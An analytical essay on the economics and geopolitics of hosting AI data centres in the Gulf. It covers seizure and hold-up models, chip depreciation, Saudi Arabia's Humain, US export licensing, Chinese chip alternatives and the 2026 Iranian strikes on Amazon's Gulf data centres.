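In one of their examples, good and bad years are equally likely and the host values next year at seven-eighths of this year. By their formulas, the company starts with about 26% of the investment that would be efficient if it could trust the host. After each good year it invests more, rising to 43%, then 70% and finally 100%. The host gets nothing until the last step. If the host valued next year at less than two-thirds of this year, the company could never safely invest the full amount.

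Over time the company's expected profits fall and the host's returns rise. Thomas and Worrall see this as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain to manufacturing, but in their version the shift is planned from the start, and the host doesn't need to break the deal to get it.

In the basic model the capital wears out within a year, so the host can seize only that year's output. An extension lets some of it last. If a fraction δ of the capital K wears out each year and the host cannot run the rest without the company, then the host can take

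y + (1 − δ)K

which is the year's output plus the scrap value of what remains. The faster capital wears out, the less there is to take. A company with short-lived equipment can therefore invest more before seizure becomes tempting, provided the host still wants the next delivery.

Carrying out the threat never to return would hurt the company too, and both sides would do better by making a new deal. Thomas and Worrall therefore also considered a milder punishment, in which the host starts again on the worst terms that the company would offer a newcomer. In their simplest example, a permanent cut-off protected the full investment if the host valued next year at least 50% as much as this year, but the milder punishment required at least about 71%. Nvidia would similarly lose sales if the US government never let it ship to a Gulf state again, so a Gulf government might doubt that a ban would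 last.

The US issues licences in batches, which resembles the gradual investment in the model. But the model assumes that a single foreign company supplies all the capital, whereas G42 probably owns many of the chips in Abu Dhabi.

### When seizing the chips would pay

A simpler calculation, which is not part of Thomas and Worrall's model, illustrates the same choice and shows how much the speed of decline matters.

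Suppose the cluster earns v a year after running costs. If the host seizes it and no new chips arrive, those earnings shrink continuously at a rate d, which combines failing parts and falling rents. The host discounts future income at a rate r. Adding up v·e^(−(r+d)t) over all future years gives the value of the seized chips:

v/(r + d)

If the host cooperates, new chips keep arriving and the cluster keeps earning v. The host gets a share s of that, after paying its part of the cost of the new chips. Its side of the deal is worth

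sv/r

Seizure pays only if the first amount is larger, which means that

s < r/(r + d)

The table uses a discount rate of 10%.

| Rate of decline (d) | Seizure pays if the host's net share is below | Earnings left after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 15% | 40% | 86% | 74% | 64% |
| 40% | 20% | 67% | 45% | 30% |

The threshold is also the smallest share of the earnings that the foreign side can leave the host without making seizure attractive. By threatening seizure, the host can demand two-thirds of the earnings if the chips decline slowly, but only a fifth if they decline quickly. An asset that never declined, which is close to true of some oil fields, would have a threshold of 100%, so in this simple model the host would always gain by taking it.

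If a chip's earnings fall at a steady rate, its resale price falls at the same rate, so resale prices can be compared with the table. The eBay prices imply a rate of about 32% for the A100 and 65% for the V100. The H100 has reportedly kept 80% of its original value, which implies a rate of only about 6%. Failing parts would add roughly 2% to 6% a year to the rate of decline if staff could repair nine in ten, and much more if they could not.

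The 2026 shortage therefore supports the 5% row, at least for a well-maintained cluster over a few years. Over a longer period, or with poor access to parts, 15% to 40% seems more likely. At 40%, a cluster that initially earned $3.3 billion a year would earn about $1 billion a year after three years.

The host's share has to be net of replacement costs because somebody must keep paying for new chips. At a 40% rate of decline, keeping earnings level means replacing 40% of the cluster's value every year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data centre pays for itself in about a year at on-demand prices, with a considerable margin for error. Replacement would then use up about 40% of each year's earnings, and the host would need a third of the remaining 60% to reach the 20% threshold. If the payback took two years, replacement would use up 80%, and the host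 would need all of the rest.

Other figures suggest a much longer payback. Blockworks cites analyst Azeem Azhar's finding that AI computing brought in $25 billion worldwide, excluding China, in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. If companies depreciate the equipment over six years, annual revenue is only about a fifth of its cost, before electricity and staff expenses. On-demand prices are among the highest in the market, which probably explains part of the difference.

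A chip shortage strengthens both the host's threat to seize the cluster and the other side's threat to cut off resupply. Old chips stay valuable, so a seized cluster is worth more to the host. Each new chip earns far more than it costs, so losing access to the next shipment hurts the host more. In a glut, both threats would weaken because the seized chips would be worth little and the host could lose money by buying more.

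### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the host would lose only future chips by seizing the cluster. But the UAE also has investments in the United States that the US government could freeze. Suppose the cluster earns 100 a year and declines at 40%, so the seized chips are worth 200. A penalty worth 100 would halve the gain and cut the threshold from 20% to 10%.

Losing software and support would have a similar effect if it reduced earnings immediately. If earnings were a third lower from the first day, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 13%. The loss could be larger for a cluster whose main attraction was OpenAI's newest models, and would be smaller for a host that planned to run models whose weights anyone can download.

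The threshold rises sharply if the host expects the US side to forgive a seizure. If shipments resumed on the old terms after three years, a host facing a 40% rate of decline would gain from seizure at any share below 60%, because it would give up only three years of cooperation. The threshold stays at 20% only if the host believes the promise of a permanent cut-off, and Thomas and Worrall's point about renegotiation is a reason to doubt that promise.

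If the host already owns the chips, it has less to take. It might collect most of the earnings, which would put its share well above 20% and probably above 40%. Removing the foreign operators might appeal to a government that wanted the computing power for itself, but it would bring in little extra money and still put the next shipment at risk.

The strongest reason to seize a cluster may be strategic advantage rather than rent. A government might believe that control of computing power over the next year or two would decide a war or determine which country led in AI, and so care much less about what the chips earned later. A discount rate of 100%, an extreme way to represent this, raises the threshold at a 40% rate of decline to 71%. The temptation would be greatest when the chips were new, before the cluster's rank had fallen.

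A patient host has the opposite incentive. At a discount rate of 5%, the threshold at the same rate of decline is only 11%. Gulf states with large savings can wait for future income more easily than Iran could in 1951 or Chile in 1971, which is a reason to expect them to keep their agreements in ordinary times.

### Buildings and power without new chips

The buildings and power plant would last for decades after the cut-off, but at a 40% rate of decline, the original chips would earn less than 2% of their starting income after ten years.

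The building would be hard to reuse. Data Gravity says that a GB300 rack draws ten times as much power as an ordinary company's rack and relies entirely on liquid cooling. A bank or a ministry could put its own servers in the hall but would need only a fraction of the power and cooling, so it would pay much less. The power station is easier to reuse, because its owner can sell electricity to homes and factories if the grid can carry it and demand is high enough.

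Suppose the host has paid for the buildings and cooling plant, and collects a fifth of the cluster's earnings in rent. If the cluster earns 100 a year, the rent is 20. At a 10% discount rate, that rent is worth 200 as long as new chips keep arriving. If deliveries stop and the rent falls 40% a year along with the chips' earnings, it is worth only 40, so the host loses four-fifths of the buildings' value even though the buildings themselves have not changed.

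The rent also gives the host a reason not to seize the chips. Once the host has paid for the buildings, almost all of the rent counts towards its net share, so a rent of 20 brings it to the 20% threshold before it collects any tax or profit. But having already paid for the buildings, the host would also find it hard to refuse worse terms. It could have refused a rent of 10 before construction, but once the buildings are finished and there is no other tenant for them, 10 is better than nothing. The US side can therefore push the rent down as long as the host's total share stays above the threshold.

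Here the host is the one exposed to hold-up, and even a delay can be expensive. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that slow approvals could significantly reduce the return on Gulf data centres because advanced chips stay at peak performance only briefly. At a 40% rate of decline, G42's approved chips would have lost about 17% of their value during the almost six months it waited for them.

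The host can escape this position by filling the buildings with chips from elsewhere. These can be worse than Nvidia's, as long as they earn more than it costs to buy them, run them and adapt the site.

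## Saudi Arabia's Humain and the alternatives open to each side

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, already runs chips from one of Nvidia's rivals, so it is a good test of how far a Gulf host can replace a supplier. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Aramco, which the Saudi government bought from its US owners in stages from 1973, now holds 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

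### Plans, licences and working chips

Humain's plans grew quickly. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. That November, Humain (2025) announced plans for as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, including some for sites in the United States. Humain also planned a data centre of at least 500 megawatts with Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) described up to 150,000 more accelerators. Humain called these Nvidia chips, while Amazon said they would include its own Trainium chips.

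On the same day, the US Commerce Department let Humain buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, less than 6% of the 600,000. That share somewhat understates Humain's access, because chips installed in the United States need no export licence, and Amazon or xAI could apply for licences of their own. Neither Humain nor the department appears to have published how many Nvidia chips have reached Saudi Arabia.

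In August 2025 Humain expected its first data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). By September 2026 it had AMD chips serving customers, but many of its larger projects were at an early stage. The table draws on Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

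| Project | Planned size | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | First AMD chips running; up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 |
| Campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 gigawatts | Work under way on the first 100 megawatts |
| Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, as a customer at Oxagon | Up to 50 megawatts | Preliminary agreement; the site opens in phases from late 2027 |
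| Al-Saad data centre in Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Out to tender, at about $1 billion |

Humain's most detailed Nvidia plan, from October 2026, would add about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which takes much of its detail from The National. Humain planned to start installing the first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 B300s, before the end of the year. The other 70 megawatts, about 21,000 chips from Nvidia's Rubin generation, would follow in mid-2027 if the parties reach final agreements. An unnamed US customer would take 50 of the 70 megawatts.

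The October plan is for less than 5% as many chips as the 600,000 total, and Humain did not say whether they count towards it. The plan may still exceed Humain's existing licence, which limits computing power rather than the number of chips. If a Rubin chip counts as 1.6 GB300s, the lower of the two ratios in SemiAnalysis's comparison of Rubin with the GB200, the plan equals about 40,000 GB300s, and Humain would need another approval unless the US customer obtained its own.

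The US customer would use about 60% of the new capacity, so Humain would depend on the US side for most of its revenue from the project as well as for the chips. Nebius gives Humain a customer outside the United States, but Nebius will probably want Nvidia or AMD chips too.

Humain has arranged to borrow more for long-lasting power infrastructure than for shorter-lived chips. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with a Saudi state lender, the National Infrastructure Fund. One provides up to $293 million for chips that would draw about 25 megawatts. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips, and that whoever controls those connections will set the terms. If the bet fails, Humain will have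 spent money on substations that have little to power.

### Other US chipmakers

Humain's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud division, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Having several suppliers helps Humain negotiate prices and protects it if one has problems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned within two weeks. While he was gone, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals. Such a change would affect a buyer with working AMD systems less.

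All four companies are American, however, and Saudi Arabia does not have the better export status that the UAE gained in July 2026. The department made Humain's approval depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute has urged it to publish. Until it does, outsiders cannot easily tell what would lead it to refuse Humain's next licence, whoever makes the chips. Competition among US chipmakers can move money from Nvidia to Humain, but it offers almost no protection against the US government.

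### Chinese chips

China is the only plausible source of large numbers of AI chips outside US control, and Huawei is its leading supplier. CSIS considers China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Chinese chips are less advanced than American ones, but China does not tightly regulate their export, and it leads in open-source models. The chips might well be good enough to run an Arabic chatbot.

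A host that wanted to replace a large US cluster would struggle to get enough Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

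Analysts' estimates from 2025 support this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the total computing power of Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026, even under assumptions it described as very generous to Huawei, including production of two million chips in 2026. Actual production looks lower than two million. The news site Forkast reports that without more foreign memory, Huawei may struggle to make even one million Ascend chips in 2026.

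Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to have as much computing power as 253,000 H100s. Matching that would take about 500,000 Ascend 950s, half of Huawei's annual output if it makes a million a year. Matching the full gigawatt would take about four million.

Huawei also has customers in China who want every chip it can make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese factories can barely meet this demand. Good figures for Huawei's exports are lacking, but in 2025 it offered Emirati customers only a few thousand older chips.

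Huawei might have more chips to sell abroad if Chinese companies bought from Nvidia again. In May 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to ten large Chinese firms, but according to Forkast the deals stalled while the firms waited for their own government's permission. The Chinese government might also choose, for political reasons, to supply chips to a Gulf state at the expense of Chinese companies.

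Even then, Chinese chips would probably replace US ones instead of adding to them. G42 had to give up Huawei to get Nvidia's chips, and a host that went back would risk its next US shipment. The value of the Chinese option to a Gulf government therefore depends on what it could do with Chinese chips alone. That value is falling relative to that of US chips, even though Huawei is selling more each year.

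### Gulf money in other countries

A Gulf state can also invest in data centres elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), describes a French-Emirati data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion and backed by the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. CSIS mentions a $1 billion Emirati commitment to AI in Africa and a G42-led deal in Vietnam. Humain plans a campus in the United States with the American company Global AI.

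These projects work better as alternative investments for Gulf money than as substitutes for data centres in the Gulf. If the US side delayed chips for Abu Dhabi, MGX could still earn a return in France, and might be able to rent computing power there. The French site would presumably use US chips too, but to cut off its supply, the US government would have to confront France as well as the UAE.

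A Gulf government that invests abroad, however, sinks its money under another government's control, as with Emirati investments in the United States. A data centre in France also can't use the substations that Humain is building in Saudi Arabia. Investing abroad is therefore most useful as an alternative before a Gulf government commits its money at home.

### Building in the United States

For US companies, the obvious alternative to the Gulf is to build at home. The United States has about 75% of the world's most advanced AI computing power, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Whether it can add more depends on how quickly companies can get electricity.

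Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. They found that the time before a site starts operating matters more than taxes, construction costs or the price of electricity. In the United States, a year's delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to working chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States. The UAE ranked first for lifetime value and the United States second, with a gap of 3.5%.

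The 3.5% is a rough measure of the UAE's leverage over a company that can already build at home. On a $10 billion site, it is about $350 million. If the UAE tried to extract more than that through rent, taxes or unwanted conditions, the company would do better in the United States. The figure also excludes the effects of the war. A six-month delay, costlier construction and war insurance would put the UAE slightly behind the United States. The model is tentative because much of the information that companies use is private.

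A company that cannot get power at home has a much weaker alternative to the Gulf. In 2024, new US power projects above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to join the grid, then took another 35 months to start operating. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Many developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. OpenAI had power for the first phase of its Abilene, Texas, site in thirteen months, faster than a typical UAE project. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to deliver, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold all it can produce through 2028.

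Delays to US data centres are easy to overstate. SemiAnalysis rejects a widely repeated claim that half of those due in 2026 are late. It blames forecasts that treat every announcement as a real project, and so count a site as delayed even if it was never on track to be finished on time.

Local opposition may be harder for developers to overcome than grid constraints. They have moved quickly partly by choosing friendly states, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that legislators in two such states, Georgia and Oklahoma, have proposed bills to block new data centres. In November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states. Developers can still move to another county, but each vote against data centres leaves them fewer places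 to build.

US federal policy could both lower and raise the cost of building data centres. A 2025 law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once, which is worth about $61 million to a 100-megawatt site. A 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan would cost the same site about $172 million if buyers bore 60% of it. Some members of Congress want a moratorium on data centres, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest attempts to block them will succeed. In late November 2026, Essaid suggested in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty over US policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. That uncertainty also affects the Gulf's supply of chips, because the US government approves their export.

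### Other hosts and the Gulf's share

A US company that cannot build at home has alternatives to the Gulf. If US projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The UAE would then be competing mainly with Finland, so it could not charge companies the full value of avoiding the US delay. If India could build a year faster, it would rise to second. Germany and South Korea are much weaker alternatives, because a typical project there takes at least 40 months.

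The Gulf also lacks the electricity to host most of the world's AI. AI data centres will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Running constantly, 100 gigawatts of data centres would use about 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 800 or so that the Gulf countries together generated in 2023. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours. The Gulf can build more power stations, but so can the United States, which generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023.

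Estimates of the Gulf's current share of AI compute vary widely. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with the equivalent of 23.1 million H100s, but *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the total for the whole world at about 20 million in May 2026. The TRG ranking evidently includes unbuilt data centres.

The real share is far smaller. In mid-November 2026 Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE's working capacity as zero, although its latest detailed satellite image of the site was a year old. The first 200 megawatts would add about 1.3% to the world total of May 2026. Even with all 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain, the increase would be less than 2%. Microsoft and others also have chips in the region, but MUFG attributes only about 5% of the most advanced computing power to all countries outside the United States, China and the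 EU combined.

### Indispensable or replaceable

CSIS nevertheless describes the Gulf states as "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI. The Gulf states have cheap energy and light regulation, while US projects wait for permits and power. Proposed "digital embassies" would let foreign governments and companies keep their data in the Gulf under their own laws. The region is also well placed to serve customers in Africa and the rest of the Middle East, where US companies compete with Chinese ones. The Middle East Institute calls the Gulf the main location for expanding US computing power abroad.

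Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf without relying on it too heavily. Besides the shortage of electricity, they point out that Gulf data centres are too far from East Asia and Oceania to give fast responses there, and cannot satisfy countries whose laws require some data to stay within their borders. They also worry about the region's ties to China and its exposure to war.

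The evidence for 2026 suggests that the Gulf is a small host that the US side could replace. But a small supplier can still have leverage, as Libya did in the tight oil market of 1970. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's computing power could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline.

The Gulf states are not yet in that position, because they have little working capacity to take offline and much of the harm would fall on them. For now, they can withhold a place to put new chips quickly. The value of that place depends on whether AI companies are shorter of power or of chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that power was the company's biggest problem. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think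 tank, argued in May that chip output had become a binding constraint. CNAS (2026) concluded that the chip shortage gave the United States more leverage over who received chips.

Microsoft may have chips waiting for electricity, while Humain has substations on the way and too few chips to use them. This gives them a good basis for a deal but does not determine who gets the better terms. When chips are scarce everywhere, Nvidia can easily find other buyers for any that Humain does not get. A cloud company with chips in storage and no electricity to run them is in a weaker position, because its chips earn nothing while it looks for another site.

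### When the alternatives change

Leverage can therefore shift even if chips never age. Suppose the US side supplies the chips, a Gulf host supplies the site and power, and together they earn 100 every year. The US side could earn 60 by using the chips elsewhere, and the host could earn 10 with Chinese chips. Under Nash's bargaining solution, each side gets what it could earn elsewhere plus half of the remaining 30, so the US side gets 75 and the host 25. The table changes one alternative at a time.

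| Change | US side's alternative | Host's alternative | US side gets | Host gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Opposition and grid delays slow US sites | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Finland, Canada and India build faster | 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Chinese chips improve | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |

A vote in Virginia or a new memory factory in China could change the terms of the deal in Riyadh even if nothing happened to the cluster. If both sides' alternatives improved enough, no deal would benefit both. For example, if their alternatives were worth 80 and 30, they would earn a total of 110 separately but only 100 together.

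The result is less certain for Chinese chips. In the bargaining models where a poor alternative has no effect, the US side would get 60, to match its alternative, and the host would get 40. If the amount the host could earn with Chinese chips rose from 10 to 30, the split would not change, because the host would already be getting 40. Threatening to switch to Chinese chips would help the host only if it could earn more than 40 with them.

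The table shows the US side as a single bargainer, but an AI company that can't get enough electricity in the US might accept Humain's terms even when the US government would prefer the chips to go to Canada.

Humain can offer little capacity before 2027. The October plan's US customer is due to get its 50 megawatts in June 2027, and the Oxagon site opens from the fourth quarter. Humain will therefore gain from the US power shortage only if the shortage lasts until then, which it may well do, since GE Vernova's turbines are sold out through 2028.

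## Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among its first targets. These were ordinary cloud sites that had been open for years. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* points out that Stargate UAE and the other big AI projects announced in 2025 were still under construction.

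### Damage and outages

The first outages in the UAE came on 1 March. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, about 60 Amazon services failed, and the company initially said only that "objects" had hit its data centres and caused sparks and fire. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon soon confirmed direct drone strikes on two sites in the UAE and damage to equipment at a third, in Bahrain, from a strike nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as calling the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre.

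Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones protect against a local failure such as a fire. The drones knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE at once, so customers who had spread their work across those two still lost service. The third zone kept running, according to an Amazon status post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Just Security therefore overstates the outage when it describes Amazon's servers in both countries as offline since early March.

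Bahrain fared worse. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that drone activity disrupted Amazon's service there again later in March. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. The first strike had affected only one site there. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that by September the damage covered several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

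Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps also released a video threatening the Stargate UAE site. Satellite images suggested in July that construction there was continuing.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the two damaged UAE zones. It was still working on the other UAE zone. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By early December, nine months after the first strikes, Amazon does not appear to have announced that the lost services were back.

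### Who bore the loss

Amazon lost buildings and equipment, though their value is unclear. It can absorb a large loss, since it planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A hypothetical $2 billion cost to replace the damaged sites would be less than 1% of that budget.

Customers bore some of the loss. Amazon said most had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. But customers are responsible for their own remote backups, and Amazon could not recover data whose only copies were in Bahrain or in the worse-hit UAE zone.

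Insurance may have covered little of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict. After the war began, war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million for every $100 million insured, by one estimate, about nineteen times the earlier price. Insurers also lowered the maximum they would cover.

The losses from a direct hit on Stargate UAE would fall mainly on the Emirati side, because G42 owns the buildings and probably many of the chips. G42 also has far fewer sites elsewhere than Amazon does to make up for the lost income.

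### The war's effect on returns

A July article in Just Security estimated that a new data centre in the UAE would probably earn lower returns than one in the United States, even under fairly conservative assumptions about the war. The estimate used a model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June, which put the UAE 3.5% ahead of the United States before the war. Two of the article's authors had helped to build that model.

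The model adds up what a 100-megawatt site would earn over twelve years, after costs and taxes, plus a value for the business that remains. It assumes that customers rent 70% of the computing power, at $10 an hour for each GB200, and that the company pays for the site with its own cash. The two war scenarios change three of the inputs. Non-IT costs cover the building, power equipment, cooling and everything else except the chips, servers and networks.

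| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | War insurance, as a share of capital spending | Value of a UAE site compared with a US one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% a year | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% a year | 7.8% lower |

A short war lowers the UAE's position by 5.2 percentage points, or roughly $520 million on a $10 billion site, and delay is the largest cause. In the model, a six-month delay costs a US site $353 million. If the cost is similar in the UAE, the delay accounts for about two-thirds of the drop and would eliminate the UAE's lead even if construction and insurance became no more expensive.

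The war gave good reasons to expect a delay. It disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and blockades of the Strait of Hormuz held up hardware deliveries, according to DW. Skilled workers may also be harder to attract. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia, so many could presumably go home.

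But the first part of Stargate UAE seems to have had a shorter delay than the one used in the model. Its two buildings were complete by December, close to the original schedule. If a developer faced no delay but still paid the extra construction and insurance costs of a short war, the UAE would stay almost 2% ahead of the United States. However, work on Stargate UAE was well under way when the war began, while a developer starting in 2026 would have to order equipment and hire staff during the conflict.

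The assumed insurance premium looks too low. A 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, so the short-war premium would be $19 million a year, only about twice the pre-war price. If the wartime quote of $5 million per $100 million was for a year's cover, insuring the whole site would cost $190 million a year, nearly 2% of its lifetime value. The price may fall quickly once fighting stops, and an owner could insure only part of the site, but a few years at that price would reduce the site's value more than the assumed delay would.

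The scenarios also omit the income an operator would lose if a strike hit a finished site. In the model, a full 100-megawatt site brings in nearly $200 million a month. An outage as long as Amazon's would cost more than $1 billion in revenue, which insurance on the building might not cover. The model also omits the interest that a developer with borrowed money would owe during a delay.

However, a small difference in revenue could outweigh the costs of a short war. Raising revenue by 5% adds about 8.5% to a site's value, so a Gulf data centre could still be the better investment if its customers would pay slightly more to have their computing nearby. They might equally demand a discount for the risk of losing service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their war estimates highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects is scarce. The result is best read as showing that a modest delay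 was enough to erase the UAE's small lead.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* also supports this view. It compares the total cost of building and running a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and the United States and finds little difference. It estimates that energy is cheaper in the United States but construction costs more. These estimates are provisional too, and exclude the time it takes to connect a large site to the grid. If they are roughly right, the UAE's main advantage was speed, which the war threatened.

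### US assets and US protection

Shortly before the war, CSIS argued that computing power would "bind Washington to the Gulf much more tightly than current doctrine acknowledges". Just Security recalls speculation that the Gulf states were buying US technology partly to keep US military support after the oil age. If data centres secured US protection, a host might reasonably accept a low rent in exchange.

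The 2026 strikes are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which an enemy avoids US property for fear of the US response. Iran hit Amazon early and repeatedly. According to Haranas, the Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the company because it supported the US military, so American ownership seems to have made the sites more attractive targets. Bahrain also hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, a much larger US commitment than a few data centres, and that did not protect Amazon either.

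The US government went to war with Iran even though Iran could easily strike US property in the Gulf. In Vernon's cases, the host government was the main political danger to a foreign company. But Amazon lost its data centres in a war that its own government had helped to start, and neither host government could do much to prevent it.

It is harder to tell whether the data centres made the United States defend the Gulf states more vigorously, because it was already fighting Iran and had bases, oil interests and allies in the region. There is also no similar war without data centres for comparison. The UAE did get easier access to US chips in July, which Just Security interprets partly as a reward for its support in the war, but that is different from protection in return for hosting data centres.

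American dependence on Gulf computing power was also still small. If OpenAI one day served a large share of its US customers from Abu Dhabi, an attack there would disrupt American businesses, and the US government would have a stronger reason to prevent it, though it could still fail to stop every drone. CSIS was mostly writing about that future, but it also warned that data centres would become targets, and compared them with the Saudi oil plants where drone strikes in 2019 disrupted nearly half of the country's production.

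For now, the hosts have to plan for their own protection. Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO told DW that data centres need the same protection as refineries and desalination plants. The UAE is considering putting some data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Either measure would add to the cost of hosting.

### Staying, leaving and building again

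Amazon could not move its buildings, but most of its customers moved their work to other regions, where Amazon could still supply computing power and storage. Amazon therefore probably kept much of its Gulf business after losing the data centres, whereas an oil company that loses its wells also loses the oil. Customers that must keep their data in the country, such as some government bodies, are harder to move.

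The strikes also destroyed part of the investment that gave host governments leverage over Amazon, since threatening to seize or tax a wrecked data centre has little force. Amazon says it will replace the damaged infrastructure, but it could delay that spending or use the money elsewhere. Its position in Bahrain is therefore closer to what it was before it opened there in 2019, when it could still ask for better terms.

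Companies have said they intend to stay. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told CNN that he was "as bullish" as ever about long-term investment in the region, although Amazon and Microsoft declined to say whether the war had affected their plans. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reported from a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away". Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran had failed to change the fundamentals behind those plans. Statements like these are easy to make, and a company that hopes for Gulf customers or capital has good reason to sound committed.

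TrendForce's *Middle East Escalation Hits Tech* (2026) reports that Nvidia temporarily closed its Dubai office in March. By May, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026), a regional Nvidia executive was saying that the war had made customers keener to have AI systems under their own control. Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the company's regional plans had not changed. Its plan with Humain for about 27,000 chips, announced the same month, makes that believable. But Nvidia mainly sells chips, and once it has delivered them, the buyer bears most of the risk of a missile strike. Its plans are therefore a poor guide to whether companies will put more of their own property in the Gulf.

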